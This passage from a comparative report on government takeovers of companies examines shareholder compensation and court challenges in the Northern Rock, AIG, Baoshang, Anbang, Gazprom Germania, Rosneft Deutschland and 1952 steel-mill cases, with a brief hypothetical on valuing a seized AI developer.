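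The longest warning periods came before Chinese takeovers, despite China's reputation for decisiveness. Other banks may have kept lending to Baoshang because they expected the state to rescue it, which would have delayed a run. The Tomorrow Group's hidden ownership also made its losses hard to trace. It is unclear how much the political system contributed to either problem.

Another problem with holding the four conditions constant is that comparing only cases in which the owner was already absent treats that absence as an accident, when the Chinese authorities had caused it. The type of government could therefore affect the speed of a takeover through the owner's absence, even if it has no further effect afterwards.

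There are too few cases to tell which of these causes matters most. Four yes-or-no conditions and two types of government make 32 possible combinations, but there are only 13 cases, counting the nine Tomorrow Group firms as one. Some of the cases are also related, such as Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, which the Treasury handled in the same year. A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, shows that a democracy can take control of a company in a day.

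All 13 are also cases in which the state stepped in. If Lloyds TSB had bought Northern Rock in September 2007, there would have been no nationalisation to time, even though the run on the bank and the gap in British law would have been the same. To find out whether deadlines or statutes cause faster takeovers, researchers would also need to study troubled companies that governments left alone.

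## What did the shareholders receive?

Northern Rock's former shareholders received nothing for their shares. Baoshang Bank's shareholders and nearly all of Anbang's also lost their whole investment. AIG's shareholders kept about a fifth of the company at first, and Rosneft remains the legal owner of its German subsidiaries. German law entitled Gazprom Germania's former owner to compensation based on the company's market value, which may have been zero.

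Most of these companies survived only because of government support, so the value of their shares depended on whether a valuer counted that support.

### Value with and without state support

Shareholders own what is left of a company after it has paid its debts. Take an invented lender, Tarn Bank, which has borrowed 30 million from its government in a crisis:

| Millions | With the state's loan | After repaying it at once |
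|---|---|---|
| Cash | 6 | 0 |
| Home loans to customers | 94 | 64 |
| Total assets | 100 | 64 |
| Debt to the state | 30 | 0 |
| Other debts | 65 | 65 |
| Left for shareholders | 5 | −1, so nothing |

If the state's loan continues, Tarn can wait for its customers to repay their home loans, and its shares are worth 5 million. If Tarn has to repay the state immediately, it uses its 6 million of cash and must raise another 24 million by selling home loans. Buyers know it must sell quickly and pay only 80% of face value, so it has to sell 30 million of loans to raise 24 million. The 6 million loss is more than the shareholders' 5 million, so the shares are worthless.

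Both columns cover the same home loans and borrowers. They differ because the state's loan gives Tarn time, and the compensation dispute is over whether the shareholders or the state are entitled to the value of that time.

Governments argue that any value created by state support belongs to taxpayers, who took the risk when nobody else would, and that paying shareholders for it would encourage other banks to gamble on a rescue. Eddie George, a governor of the Bank of England, said in a 1993 lecture that losses should fall first on shareholders and any benefits should go first to the Bank. The Upper Tribunal's *Nationalisation of Shares in Northern Rock plc* (2011), a ruling on the shareholders' appeal against their valuation, summarises his principles.

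Shareholders can reply that a bank may be solvent but short of cash, and that central banks lend in emergencies for this reason. After nationalising Tarn, the state can also wait for customers to repay instead of holding the fire sale, and keep the 5 million. The shareholders' case therefore depends largely on whether the owners of a solvent bank are entitled to count on emergency lending. Parliament decided that Northern Rock's owners were not entitled to count on it.

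### Northern Rock

The Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 and the Treasury's compensation order required the valuer to make four assumptions:

- The Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their financial assistance.
- They would provide no more, apart from the Bank's ordinary lending to the market.
- Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern.
- It was in insolvency administration.

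The Act imposed the first two on every bank nationalised under it. The Treasury chose to add the others for Northern Rock, with Parliament's approval.

Andrew Caldwell, an independent valuer, was appointed in September 2008 after a competitive tender to value the shares as they stood immediately before the transfer on 22 February. Northern Rock's February balance sheet showed £106.3 billion of assets and £104.7 billion of liabilities, which left £1.63 billion for shareholders.

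Caldwell then assumed that the bank had repaid the £25.4 billion it owed the Bank of England. He notionally raised this from £0.7 billion of cash, £1.6 billion of government bonds and £27.1 billion of mortgages, which he valued at 85% of their book value. The 15% discount cost £4.07 billion and turned the surplus into a deficit of £2.44 billion. He projected that if an administrator gradually sold the remaining assets, the deficit would grow to £5.68 billion by December 2013, partly because of interest owed to creditors.

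On Caldwell's figures, any discount above about 6.6% would have eliminated the surplus, so the result did not depend on using exactly 15%. The main expert for Harbinger, a hedge fund that challenged the valuation, accepted the 15% discount, and the Upper Tribunal thought it was, if anything, favourable to shareholders.

Harbinger instead challenged the assumption that Northern Rock had repaid its loans. The fund had an interest in £277 million of preference shares, which are paid before ordinary shares. It argued that "withdrawn" meant only that the Bank of England had demanded its money back. On that reading, Harbinger said, an administrator could have sold the mortgages over about five years, repaid every creditor and paid the preference shareholders in full, with a little left for ordinary shareholders. It called Caldwell's hypothetical sale a "destruction in value" because, it said, no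 market could absorb so many mortgages in a day.

The judges accepted Caldwell's reading, although the Court of Appeal split two to one, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation* (2013). Harbinger's reading would have let the bank keep public money for years after that money was supposed to be gone. But Harbinger was right that the government would never have to suffer the hypothetical loss, because nationalisation gave the Treasury the mortgages and the time to collect on them.

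Britain also had little freedom to pay shareholders more, because the European Commission approved the nationalisation on condition that any compensation followed "an independent valuation of the company without any State support".

About 150,000 small shareholders, like the hedge funds, lost their investment. The law firm CMS reports that in the earlier case over the terms themselves, the High Court expressed sympathy for long-term holders. The court could not treat them separately because the claimants had not distinguished between people who bought before the crisis and funds that bought during it.

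### AIG

Nobody appraised AIG's shares before the US government claimed its 79.9% stake. Existing shareholders kept their shares, which at first represented the other 20.1% of the company, and could still sell them on the stock exchange. Additional federal support later diluted their stake further.

The government received $22.7 billion from selling the shares it had obtained through the first loan. Nearly all of this was profit, since it had paid almost nothing for the stake beyond agreeing to lend. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by former AIG chief executive Maurice Greenberg, claimed about $40 billion for the dilution of existing shares. It based the claim on AIG's share price as of 24 September 2008, eight days after the rescue.

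The trial judge awarded nothing. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so the shareholders had lost nothing by giving up most of the company. The share price on 24 September was no help to Starr because it already reflected the government's support. The judge wrote that common sense suggested returning the $22.7 billion, but that the law looked to "the property owner's loss, not to the Government's gain". (An appeal court rejected Starr's claim in 2017 for a different reason.)

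The same reasoning left Northern Rock's shareholders with nothing. In Britain, Parliament set the rule before the valuation, whereas in the United States a judge applied it almost seven years after the rescue.

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, argued that the judge's method could be challenged. A week after the judgment, the Supreme Court decided *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, about raisins that the government made growers and processors set aside. The government wanted to reduce their compensation by the amount they gained from higher raisin prices. The Court refused, and said that compensation was normally the property's market value when the government took it. Under that rule, Starr might have been able to claim the market price regardless of what had produced it.

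### Baoshang Bank

According to the regulators' inspection, Baoshang's shareholders had 31.8 billion yuan of equity, and the central bank said they would lose all of it. Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s First Bank Failure in Decades* (2020) reports that the inspection also found a shortfall of 220 billion yuan in the bank's finances. With losses that large, the shares had no value without public money.

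Most of the lost equity belonged to the Tomorrow Group, which had drained the bank. The other shareholders owned about 11%, which would have been worth roughly 3.5 billion yuan. They also lost their entire stake, although regulators blamed the collapse on the controlling shareholder and insiders.

Creditors did better, depending on their size:

| Creditor | Amount recovered |
|---|---|
| Individual depositors | All their deposits, with interest |
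| Companies owed less than 50 million yuan (about $7 million) | Everything |
| Larger creditors | About 90% on average |

Caixin reported that the larger creditors lost about 30 billion yuan in total, which implies that Baoshang owed them around 300 billion. The central bank said creditors would have recovered less than 60% on average without state help. If that average applied to the larger creditors, public money saved them at least 90 billion yuan. The authorities used a total of about 170 billion yuan in public funds, including central bank loans and money from the national deposit insurance fund.

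Chinese officials made some lenders share the loss, whereas public loans let Northern Rock and AIG keep paying their lenders. A British or American creditor of Baoshang's size would probably have preferred its own government's approach, even though Northern Rock's shareholders fared no better under it.

### Anbang

Anbang's shareholders lost their stakes because the regulator decided that much of the company's capital had never been legitimate. In April 2018, the state-run China Insurance Security Fund put 60.8 billion yuan into the insurer. Pan (2018) reported in *Bailout Fund Injects $9.66 Billion Into Anbang* that Anbang's registered capital still stayed at 61.9 billion yuan.

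The fund's money replaced the old shareholders' capital, so the fund came to own 98.23% of the company. If the money had been added to the existing capital, the total would have doubled to 122.7 billion yuan and the old shareholders would have kept about half of the company.

The regulator made room for the new money by revoking its approval of earlier capital injections. *CISF gives Anbang capital injection* (Li, 2018) reports that the regulator said these had involved illegal fundraising and forged documents. The official statement, quoted by China Banking News, accused "some shareholders" of paying with funds that were not their own, yet almost all the old capital disappeared. That would make sense if Anbang's founder, Wu Xiaohui, was behind nearly all the shareholders, which is plausible given the company's opaque ownership.

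The remaining 1.1 billion yuan of capital belonged to two state-owned companies, the carmaker SAIC and the oil company Sinopec. They seem to have been the only old shareholders to keep their stakes.

The shares might have been worthless anyway. Anbang's liabilities exceeded its assets by 82.8 billion yuan at the end of June 2018, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2020). If that figure already included the fund's money, the gap without it would have been about 144 billion. Policyholders were much better off than shareholders. Caixin's *Anbang to Disband and Liquidate as Restructuring Ends* (2020) reported that Anbang paid out about 800 billion yuan of policies from asset sales, and that its successor, Dajia, took on another 700 billion as longer-term policies.

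In July 2021 the fund tried to sell its 98.23% of Dajia for 33.38 billion yuan, according to Insurance Journal (2021). That was a little over half of what it had put into Anbang. Nobody bid, even after the sellers cut the price by a tenth. Caixin's *Talk of Incentives Doesn’t Entice Investors to Bid on Anbang Assets* (2021) attributes this to a shortage of investors who were both rich enough and qualified to own an insurer, so the failed sale does not prove that Dajia was worth less than the asking price.

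What remained of Anbang did not get permission to start bankruptcy proceedings until August 2024, according to Caixin's *Anbang Insurance Gets Green Light to Start Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2024). By then the old private shareholders had no stake in anything the liquidation might recover.

### The German companies

Rosneft lost control of its German companies in 2022 but kept the shares. The German government also cut the financial ties between Rosneft and these companies, according to Rigzone's *Germany to Tweak Rosneft Trusteeship to Avert Sanctions*. Rosneft can still sell its stake, which includes 54% of the PCK refinery, but few buyers would pay full price for a company whose voting rights a German agency controls and whose business partners depend on sanctions exemptions.

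The German government still preferred a voluntary sale of Rosneft's German assets in March 2026, according to OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions* (2026). The buyer would pay Rosneft in a sale, whereas an expropriation under the Energy Security Act would require payment of the shares' market value. For the trusteeship, the Act provides "appropriate" compensation only if the restrictions go beyond what German owners must normally tolerate for the public good. An owner must apply within a month of the trusteeship's end and be able to invoke the constitutional right to property. A company controlled by a foreign state might not qualify.

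Gazprom Germania's owner lost all its shares in the company. In November 2022 the economics ministry reduced the share capital of the company, by then called SEFE, to zero to offset the company's losses. A new federal holding company then put in €225.6 million and became the sole shareholder. The ministry said that compensation would depend on the market value of the old shares, which it was still assessing (BMWK, 2022).

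The ministry described SEFE as over-indebted and close to insolvency. SEFE said only that its equity was "almost completely used up" because it had to buy expensive replacement gas. Russian sanctions had made that gas necessary, so the Russian state had helped destroy the value for which a Russian owner might seek compensation.

Unlike the British Act, the German law does not say whether a valuer should ignore state support. The state loans available to SEFE rose from €11.8 billion to €13.8 billion that November. A former owner could argue that SEFE was worth something despite its debts, because it later recovered. By July 2024 Germany had received €275 million from SEFE as partial repayment of the bailout, according to Bloomberg's *Germany Earned €275 Million From Shareholding in Former Unit of Gazprom* (2024). The government could answer that SEFE recovered only because of those loans and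 the public capital that followed.

### Were Western shareholders treated better?

| Company | What the old shareholders received | Who set the value | Published method | How to contest the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock | Nothing | An independent valuer | Yes, in law and in a consultation document | Review by the valuer, then a tribunal |
| AIG | They kept about 20% at first | No valuer; the government made an offer | No | Lawsuit for damages |
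| Gazprom Germania | Market value, still undecided in November 2022 | The economics ministry, with the finance ministry's agreement | Market value, with no rule on state support | Germany's Federal Court of Justice |
| Rosneft Deutschland | It kept the shares without control | No valuation for a purchase so far | Market value if the state expropriates | Federal Court of Justice after an expropriation |
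| Baoshang Bank | Nothing | Firms hired by the working group | Summary results only | Through the bankruptcy |
| Anbang | Nothing for nearly all private shareholders | No valuer; the regulator cancelled the capital | No | No amount to contest |

The payments alone are weak evidence that Western governments treated shareholders better. Northern Rock's small investors and Baoshang's minority shareholders both received nothing. AIG's shareholders did better, but the Federal Reserve had no power to take their shares. Rosneft kept legal ownership mainly because Germany feared Russian retaliation and a large compensation bill.

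The largest owners of Anbang and Baoshang were accused of looting or defrauding their own companies, while nobody accused the small shareholders of Northern Rock, a badly run bank, of any wrongdoing.

The British case stands out for its procedure. Caldwell published his approach for consultation in December 2009, gave his first answer in March 2010 and reviewed it in October after complaints. More than 440 former shareholders then took the matter to the Upper Tribunal, which published detailed reasons.

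Caldwell was independent, but he worked from assumptions written by the government, which would have to pay. The tribunal could send his valuation back to him only if it was unreasonable, and could not substitute its own figure. Going to the tribunal was expensive, and the chairman of the shareholders' action group could not afford a lawyer, so the small investors' case relied largely on arguments from Harbinger, a hedge fund with preference shares.

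An independent valuation would hardly have changed the outcome at Baoshang, where the shortfall was about seven times the bank's equity. The effect at Anbang is less clear, because the published estimate of its insolvency dates from four months after the takeover, when officials were running it. A minority shareholder who had paid with legitimate funds would have had good reason to want a valuation as of the takeover date.

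An outside check might also have protected the public. Fu Fei, a deputy head of Anbang's working group, was sentenced to 13 years in prison and has appealed, according to Caixin's *China Anbang Cleanup Official Appeals Sentence* (2025). He accepts responsibility for some bribery-related misconduct but denies that he abused his power in disposing of Anbang's assets or caused losses to the state.

### Valuing a profitable company

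The assumption that state support had ended decided Northern Rock's case, but it would make little difference to the valuation of a healthy company with no emergency loan. If the state took over such a company, the owners would suffer a real loss, and the government would need another way to measure it.

The market price is the obvious starting point for valuing a listed company's shares, but rumours of a seizure can push it down before the government acts. A privately held company may have only the price investors paid in its last funding round, which could be months old.

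Most of the value of a fast-growing company also lies in profits it has not yet made. A standard formula for a company with steady growth is:

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose an AI developer expects to make $10 billion next year and investors require a return of 10%. If investors expect no growth, the company is worth $100 billion. At 5% annual growth it is worth $200 billion, and at 8% it is worth $500 billion. Two honest valuers could therefore differ by $300 billion if one expects 5% growth and the other expects 8%.

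The formula stops working if growth is expected to match or exceed the required return indefinitely. In a rapid takeoff, the valuer would have to forecast how long exceptional growth could last and how much of it competitors would capture. The valuation date would matter far more than it did for Northern Rock, because a few weeks of progress could change the forecast.

A developer might also owe part of its profits to state support, such as government contracts or export controls that hold back foreign rivals. Officials could argue that taxpayers should not pay for value that public policy created. The owners could reply that every company benefits from some laws and suffers from others, and that market value already includes both.

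A large compensation bill need not delay a seizure if the law lets the government take control first and settle the price afterwards. Caldwell issued his first valuation 25 months after Northern Rock's shares passed to the Treasury.

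## Could the courts stop or reverse a takeover?

Courts have undone only one of the seizures compared so far, President Truman's 1952 seizure of the American steel mills. Judges in the United States, Britain and Germany later heard challenges over AIG, Northern Rock and Rosneft Deutschland. In each case the government kept what it had taken and paid the former owners nothing. No lawsuit against a Chinese takeover appears to have become public.

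A court that finds for the owners can help them in three ways:

| Remedy | When it comes | What the owners get |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the seizure | Before officials take control | They keep the company |
| Reversing the seizure | Weeks or months afterwards | They get the company back |
| Awarding money | Usually years afterwards | Payment, while the state keeps the company |

A takeover becomes harder to reverse as time passes. When Britain seized Bradford & Bingley, it moved the bank's savings accounts to Abbey within a weekend. A judge who cancelled the seizure a year later could hardly have moved the accounts back.

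### The steel mills, April to June 1952

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers' union was about to start a national strike that would have halted production while the army needed steel, according to Longhouse's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)*. The companies' managers kept running the mills, now on the government's behalf.

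The companies were in court the next morning. One judge refused to order an immediate halt to the seizure, and the case passed to another, David Pine. The government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told Pine that courts had no power to control what a president did in an emergency, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman's order had cited the country's laws as well as the Constitution, but Baldridge relied only on the president's inherent powers.

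Pine ruled against the government on 29 April. An appeal court suspended his ruling the next day so that the Supreme Court could consider the case, and Sawyer kept control of the mills in the meantime. The justices heard arguments on 12 and 13 May and ruled 6–3 against Truman on 2 June, according to Annenberg Classroom. The government returned the mills the same day, and the workers began a strike that lasted 53 days.

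Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress to seize property, and that Truman had neither. Lawyers more often cite a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson (1952), in *Concurring Opinion (Jackson)*, saw both practical advantages and "grave dangers" in broad, undefined presidential powers. As Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* explains, he sorted presidential actions into three categories:

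1. Congress has authorised the action. The president's power is then at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances.
3. The action goes against what Congress has decided, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its weakest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies to end strikes but had chosen other methods. It had also passed laws allowing seizures under certain conditions, which Truman had not tried to meet. On this view, an emergency does not give the president a power that Congress left out when it dealt with the subject.

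Several things helped the courts move so quickly. The steel companies were solvent and could afford good lawyers. The dispute was about the law, so the judges did not need to hear months of evidence. The same managers had run the mills throughout, so the government could return the mills in a day.

The companies also had a reason not to rely on getting compensation later. Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could claim compensation when officials took their property without legal authority. AIG's shareholders faced a similar problem six decades later.

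### AIG: an unlawful deal, but no money

Starr International sued the US government over AIG in November 2011, more than three years after the rescue. It brought the case in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears claims for money against the government. By the 2014 trial, the government had sold all its AIG shares, so it had no stake left to return.

In June 2015 the trial judge, Thomas Wheeler, ruled that the government's acquisition of AIG's equity was an illegal exaction, meaning that the government had taken property without legal authority. Wheeler held that section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed the government to charge interest on a loan but not to demand ownership as well. But he awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan.

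Both sides appealed. In May 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that Starr had no right to bring the claim, according to the case summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States*. The court reasoned that any harm from handing over equity too cheaply had fallen on AIG, so the claim belonged to AIG alone. It cancelled Wheeler's finding of illegality without deciding whether he was right. On 26 March 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

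Starr therefore lost twice, on largely unrelated grounds. Wheeler thought the deal was unlawful but had cost the shareholders nothing. The appeal judges did not decide whether it was lawful. After six and a half years of litigation, American courts had still not settled whether the Federal Reserve could demand 79.9% of a company in return for a loan.

By then, Congress had passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial regulation law that restricted section 13(3) to programmes open to many borrowers. The Federal Reserve can no longer use the section to rescue one failing company. In exchange, the Act allowed the government to seize a large financial company that refuses to cooperate, a power it had lacked in 2008.

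### A judge with 24 hours

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act requires a court's approval before a contested seizure. The Treasury secretary first needs a recommendation, normally from two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the board of the FDIC, the agency that takes over failed banks. The recommendation must consider whether a private rescue is likely and why ordinary bankruptcy would not do. govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the official text, then sets out these steps:

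1. The secretary tells the company. If its board consents, the secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, and no judge is involved.
2. If the board refuses, the secretary sends a sealed petition to the federal district court in Washington.
3. The judge holds a confidential hearing, where the company can object.
4. The judge considers two findings: that the firm is a financial company, and that it is in default or in danger of default. The government wins unless one of them is "arbitrary and capricious", a lenient test that asks roughly whether officials had a rational basis.
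5. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, the government wins automatically.

If the Treasury files a petition at six o'clock on a Friday evening, the company's lawyers have until six on Saturday to persuade the judge that the Treasury's view of the company's finances is irrational. If the judge has not ruled by then, the FDIC takes over anyway.

A company that wins gets only brief relief, because the judge must give the secretary written reasons and an immediate chance to correct and refile the petition. If the company loses, it has 30 days to appeal, but no court can suspend the seizure in the meantime, and the appeal judges apply the same lenient test to the same question. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case while it is secret risks a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison.

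The hearing is secret because news of it could start a run on the company. The short deadline weakens the court's check on officials. A judge cannot properly test the accounts of a firm with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets in one day, and the government wins by default if the judge does not rule in time. But officials still have to put their reasons in writing before they act, because they know a judge will read them. Chinese regulators and the British Treasury did not have to prepare findings for a judge before acting.

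The rule also gives directors a strong reason to agree. They cannot appeal once they consent, but the Act protects those who consented in good faith from shareholders' lawsuits. AIG's board could have chosen bankruptcy in 2008, but if Title II had existed then, the government could have taken over the parent company against the votes of all 12 directors.

The 24-hour rule was still in the US Code in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§5382 Judicial Review*, but no Treasury secretary seems to have used it. It was not needed for Silicon Valley Bank, because older law already provided a receiver for deposit-taking banks. The rule covers only financial companies, and a firm can qualify through its activities alone only if financial activities bring in at least 85% of its revenue, so a technology company would normally fall outside it.

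### Northern Rock: four years to Strasbourg

The High Court of Justice noted that Northern Rock's former shareholders accepted the bank's nationalisation and challenged only the rules for valuing their shares. They argued that these rules violated their property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

Even a complete victory would not have guaranteed them money, because British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare that it conflicts with the Convention, but ministers and Parliament then decide whether to change it. The judges could have cancelled the Treasury's separate compensation order, but the assumption that all public support had ended was in the Act itself.

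The claimants had different interests. The hedge fund SRM began building its 11.5% stake on 14 September 2007, the day the Bank of England's support became official. RAB Capital's fund began buying its 8.2% five days later. Dennis Grainger and other small investors represented about 150,000 people, many of whom had received shares as customers or employees in or after 1997. The insurer Legal & General, which held 4.3% mainly for pension funds and unit trusts, also took part.

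The shareholders said Northern Rock had been a going concern with good mortgages and more assets than debts. They argued that regulators shared the blame for the bank's trouble, that shareholders could reasonably expect emergency support, and that the government had treated other banks better. They also accused the Treasury of using the valuation rules to keep more than a fair return on its help.

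The dispute depended a good deal on what "solvent" meant. Under ordinary British insolvency law, a company that cannot pay its bills on time is insolvent, even if its assets exceed its debts. Banking officials call such a bank solvent but short of cash, and Northern Rock fitted that description. The shareholders could therefore quote officials who had called the bank solvent, while the government could answer that the bank would have gone into insolvency proceedings without public money.

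The two judges heard the case over three days in January 2009 and rejected it on 13 February, nine days short of a year after the nationalisation. The Court of Appeal agreed in July. Under the Convention, governments have wide freedom in economic policy, and judges intervene only when a legislature's decision is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It was therefore not enough for the shareholders to show that another rule would have been fairer.

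Grainger and other small shareholders then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which declared their application inadmissible in July 2012 without a full hearing. The court accepted the government's argument that compensation could encourage other banks to rely on a rescue.

The dispute over the independent valuer's assessment ran alongside this case and ended in the Court of Appeal in 2013. By then the shareholders had been in litigation for about five years without winning any compensation. The government had sold most of Northern Rock's healthy business to Virgin Money at the start of 2012, before either dispute ended.

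### Rosneft Deutschland: one court, first and last

Rosneft's challenge took five months. The two German companies under trusteeship and their two parent companies, in Moscow and Luxembourg, sued on 13 October 2022. The Federal Administrative Court questioned witnesses on 7 and 8 March 2023 and dismissed the case on 14 March, when the trusteeship order had one day left to run.

German administrative cases normally start in a local court and can pass through two further levels. Under the Energy Security Act's consolidated text, *EnSiG* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court is the first and last court for challenges to trusteeships. This avoids the years that appeals can add, which matters when an order lasts six months, but it gives the owner only one attempt. After the judgment, Rosneft could only complain to the Federal Constitutional Court, as Reed Smith's *German fiduciary administration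 over Rosneft subsidiaries* (2023) explains.

Under the Act, the trusteeship also continues during a lawsuit unless the court grants the owner's request to suspend it. If the court cancels an order, it can rule that the trustee's earlier actions remain valid. Rosneft could therefore have recovered its votes and still been bound by contracts that the trustee had signed.

The government asked the court to dismiss the case without a decision on its merits, arguing that companies controlled by the Russian state had no right to sue. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) rejected this argument. It held that under German law a shareholder has voting rights regardless of who owns it, and that any company whose legal rights the state infringes must be able to defend them in court.

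The judges also rejected the ministry's claim that it had already heard the owners. Its talks had been with Rosneft Deutschland's staff, and officials had never said clearly that they intended to impose a trusteeship. But the law allows the authorities to skip a hearing if giving even very short notice would probably make their action too late. Judges apply this exception strictly, based on what officials knew when they acted. Here they accepted the exception because of Gazprom's earlier attempt to liquidate its own German subsidiary and the warnings about cash withdrawals.

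*Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's summary of its ruling, states that even a low probability of disruption was enough to justify the trusteeship, because energy supply is so important. A failure at the Schwedt refinery could have affected ambulances, the fire service, and heating in homes and schools. Rosneft's German subsidiaries had also not prepared properly for an interruption in Russian oil supplies.

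Rosneft accused the ministry of using the trusteeship to impose an embargo on Russian oil that had no legal basis. The judges checked this against the ministry's file, which showed that officials were discussing a trusteeship more than two months before Germany promised its EU partners to give up Russian pipeline oil. The officials had imposed it only when the cash seemed to be at risk.

The court found that the government owed no compensation for these six months because Rosneft had kept its shares. The judges also relied on the Act's six-month renewal deadline when they called the power proportionate.

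The ministry extended the trusteeship the day after it won in court, according to Reuters' *Russia's Rosneft takes first step for constitutional lawsuit against German trusteeship*. Rosneft went to the Constitutional Court, which issued a decision in November 2024, but the trusteeship continued.

### What Chinese law allows on paper

Under Chinese law, the owner of a seized bank can object by asking for administrative reconsideration, in which officials review the seizure, or by suing under the Administrative Litigation Law.

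When a national regulator made the decision, the same regulator reconsiders it. The 2001 reconsideration rules of the People's Bank of China, the central bank, assigned its legal staff to examine complaints and draft the answers. An owner who is still dissatisfied can go to court or ask the State Council, China's cabinet, for a ruling. The State Council's ruling is final, so an owner who chooses that option cannot then go to court.

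The Administrative Litigation Law looks quite favourable to owners. The agency has to prove it acted lawfully. Chinese exam notes on business law list the decisions people can challenge, including requisitions, the freezing of property and interference with a company's freedom to run its business. A takeover could fit the last category. The law excludes acts of state, such as defence and diplomacy, and decisions that another law makes final. Neither exclusion explicitly covers the takeover of a financial firm.

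Other exclusions would matter more in practice. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court listed further actions that owners cannot challenge in an administrative lawsuit:

- Police and state security measures under the criminal procedure law. This probably covers the detention of an owner such as Anbang's Wu Xiaohui in a criminal case.
- Administrative guidance, meaning advice that is not formally binding. Regulators could describe the monthly advice they gave Baoshang in this way.
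- Preparation, research and consultation before a decision. An owner who learned of a planned takeover would have to wait until it happened.

A Chinese court can therefore review a takeover order but not most of what leads up to it.

In China, as in Germany, suing does not normally suspend the official decision. According to study notes for China's tax adviser exam, a court can suspend a decision that would cause irreparable harm, but only if the suspension would not damage state or public interests. Regulators justify a bank takeover by the need to protect depositors, so an owner would find that condition hard to meet. Even if the court later finds the decision unlawful, it can let the decision stand when cancelling it would seriously harm state or public interests.

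The legal deadlines are short. A regulator normally has 60 days to decide on a reconsideration, and the owner then has 15 days to sue. The first court should rule within six months. The loser has 15 days to appeal, and the second court should rule within three months. If everyone met these deadlines, an owner who complained on the day of the takeover would get a final judgment in about a year, much sooner than Starr did. But courts can extend their deadlines.

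A smaller dispute suggests why owners might not sue. In December 2020 the car dealer Zhengtong asked China's banking and insurance regulator to reconsider a decision by its Shanghai office about a finance company Zhengtong had founded. The regulator upheld the decision on 22 February 2021. Zhengtong had until 9 March to sue but decided not to, according to 格隆匯's *正通汽車(01728.HK):公司決定不提起行政訴訟申請* (2021). Its lawyers thought it had little chance of winning, and the company feared a lawsuit might disrupt its plans to bring in a new investor.

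The owners of Anbang and the Tomorrow Group had even less reason to expect help from the courts. Their founders were in custody, several national agencies backed the regulators, and Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Tomorrow Group made its known objections on social media, not in court. Someone may still have filed a lawsuit that left no public record, since Chinese courts can refuse to accept a case and publish only some of their decisions.

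### Who can sue for a seized company

A government that takes over a company may also gain control of its right to sue. After the Federal Circuit decided that Starr's claim belonged to AIG, only AIG's board could have pursued it. Starr had already asked the board to do so, and the board had refused in January 2013. The government no longer held any shares by then, so it could not outvote the other shareholders, but the directors still had little wish to sue over a loan that had saved the company.

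In Germany, the two companies under trusteeship withdrew their lawsuits on 15 February 2023, four months after filing them. The trustee held the voting rights in both companies and could instruct their managers. The case continued because the parent companies had also sued in their own names, and German law treated their loss of voting rights as an injury.

Owners in China could have more trouble challenging a takeover in court. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, a shareholders' meeting or board can sue in the company's name when officials interfere with its business, but at Anbang the working group had assumed the powers of both. An individual shareholder might argue that the takeover violated its own rights, but a court would first have to accept that the shareholder had rights separate from the company's.

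A receiver normally acquires the directors' powers, which can leave the old board unable to challenge the takeover on the company's behalf. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act avoids this problem by letting the old board appeal. The appeal does little to hinder the government, because it is narrow and the government already controls the company.

### From seizure to final judgment

| Case | State gained control | Last ruling | Time between them | Result |
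|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 days | The owners got the mills back |
| Rosneft Deutschland, first order | 16 September 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 179 days | The trusteeship stood |
| Northern Rock, compensation rules | 22 February 2008 | July 2012 | About 4 years and 5 months | The rules stood |
| Northern Rock, valuation | 22 February 2008 | 2013 | About 5 years | No payment |
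| AIG | 16 September 2008 | 26 March 2018 | About 9 years and 6 months | No payment |
| Chinese takeovers | 2018 to 2020 | None known | None | None known |

Rosneft's time increases to about two years and two months if it is counted up to the Constitutional Court's decision. For AIG, the last date is the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case.

The two quick cases were about whether the state could stay in control, and the slow ones were about money. Money cases take longer partly because working out compensation requires valuers, experts and accounts, while judges can often use documents and a few witnesses to decide whether an order was legal. Owners also have less reason to hurry over money. Starr waited more than three years to sue, which accounts for a third of the total time.

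No court delayed the state in taking control in any of these cases. Even Truman, who lost in court, held the mills for the whole 55 days. Judicial review therefore explains very little of the difference in speed between the Chinese and Western takeovers.

### Do courts restrain officials who win?

The German case is the best evidence that courts can stop or reverse a takeover. The judges relied on a memo in which officials had explained why they would not hear the owners first. Officials who expected no lawsuit would have had less need to write the memo, and writing it may have delayed them by a few days.

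The court continued to scrutinize the ministry after the government won. In December 2023, in the lawsuit over the first extension, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2023) ordered the ministry to submit reports without redactions. The ministry also had to justify every renewal with new facts, knowing that Rosneft might challenge it. But governments can change the rules that restrain them, and the 2026 law removed the renewal deadline that had helped the government win in 2023. Rosneft's lawsuit against the new open-ended order is on hold.

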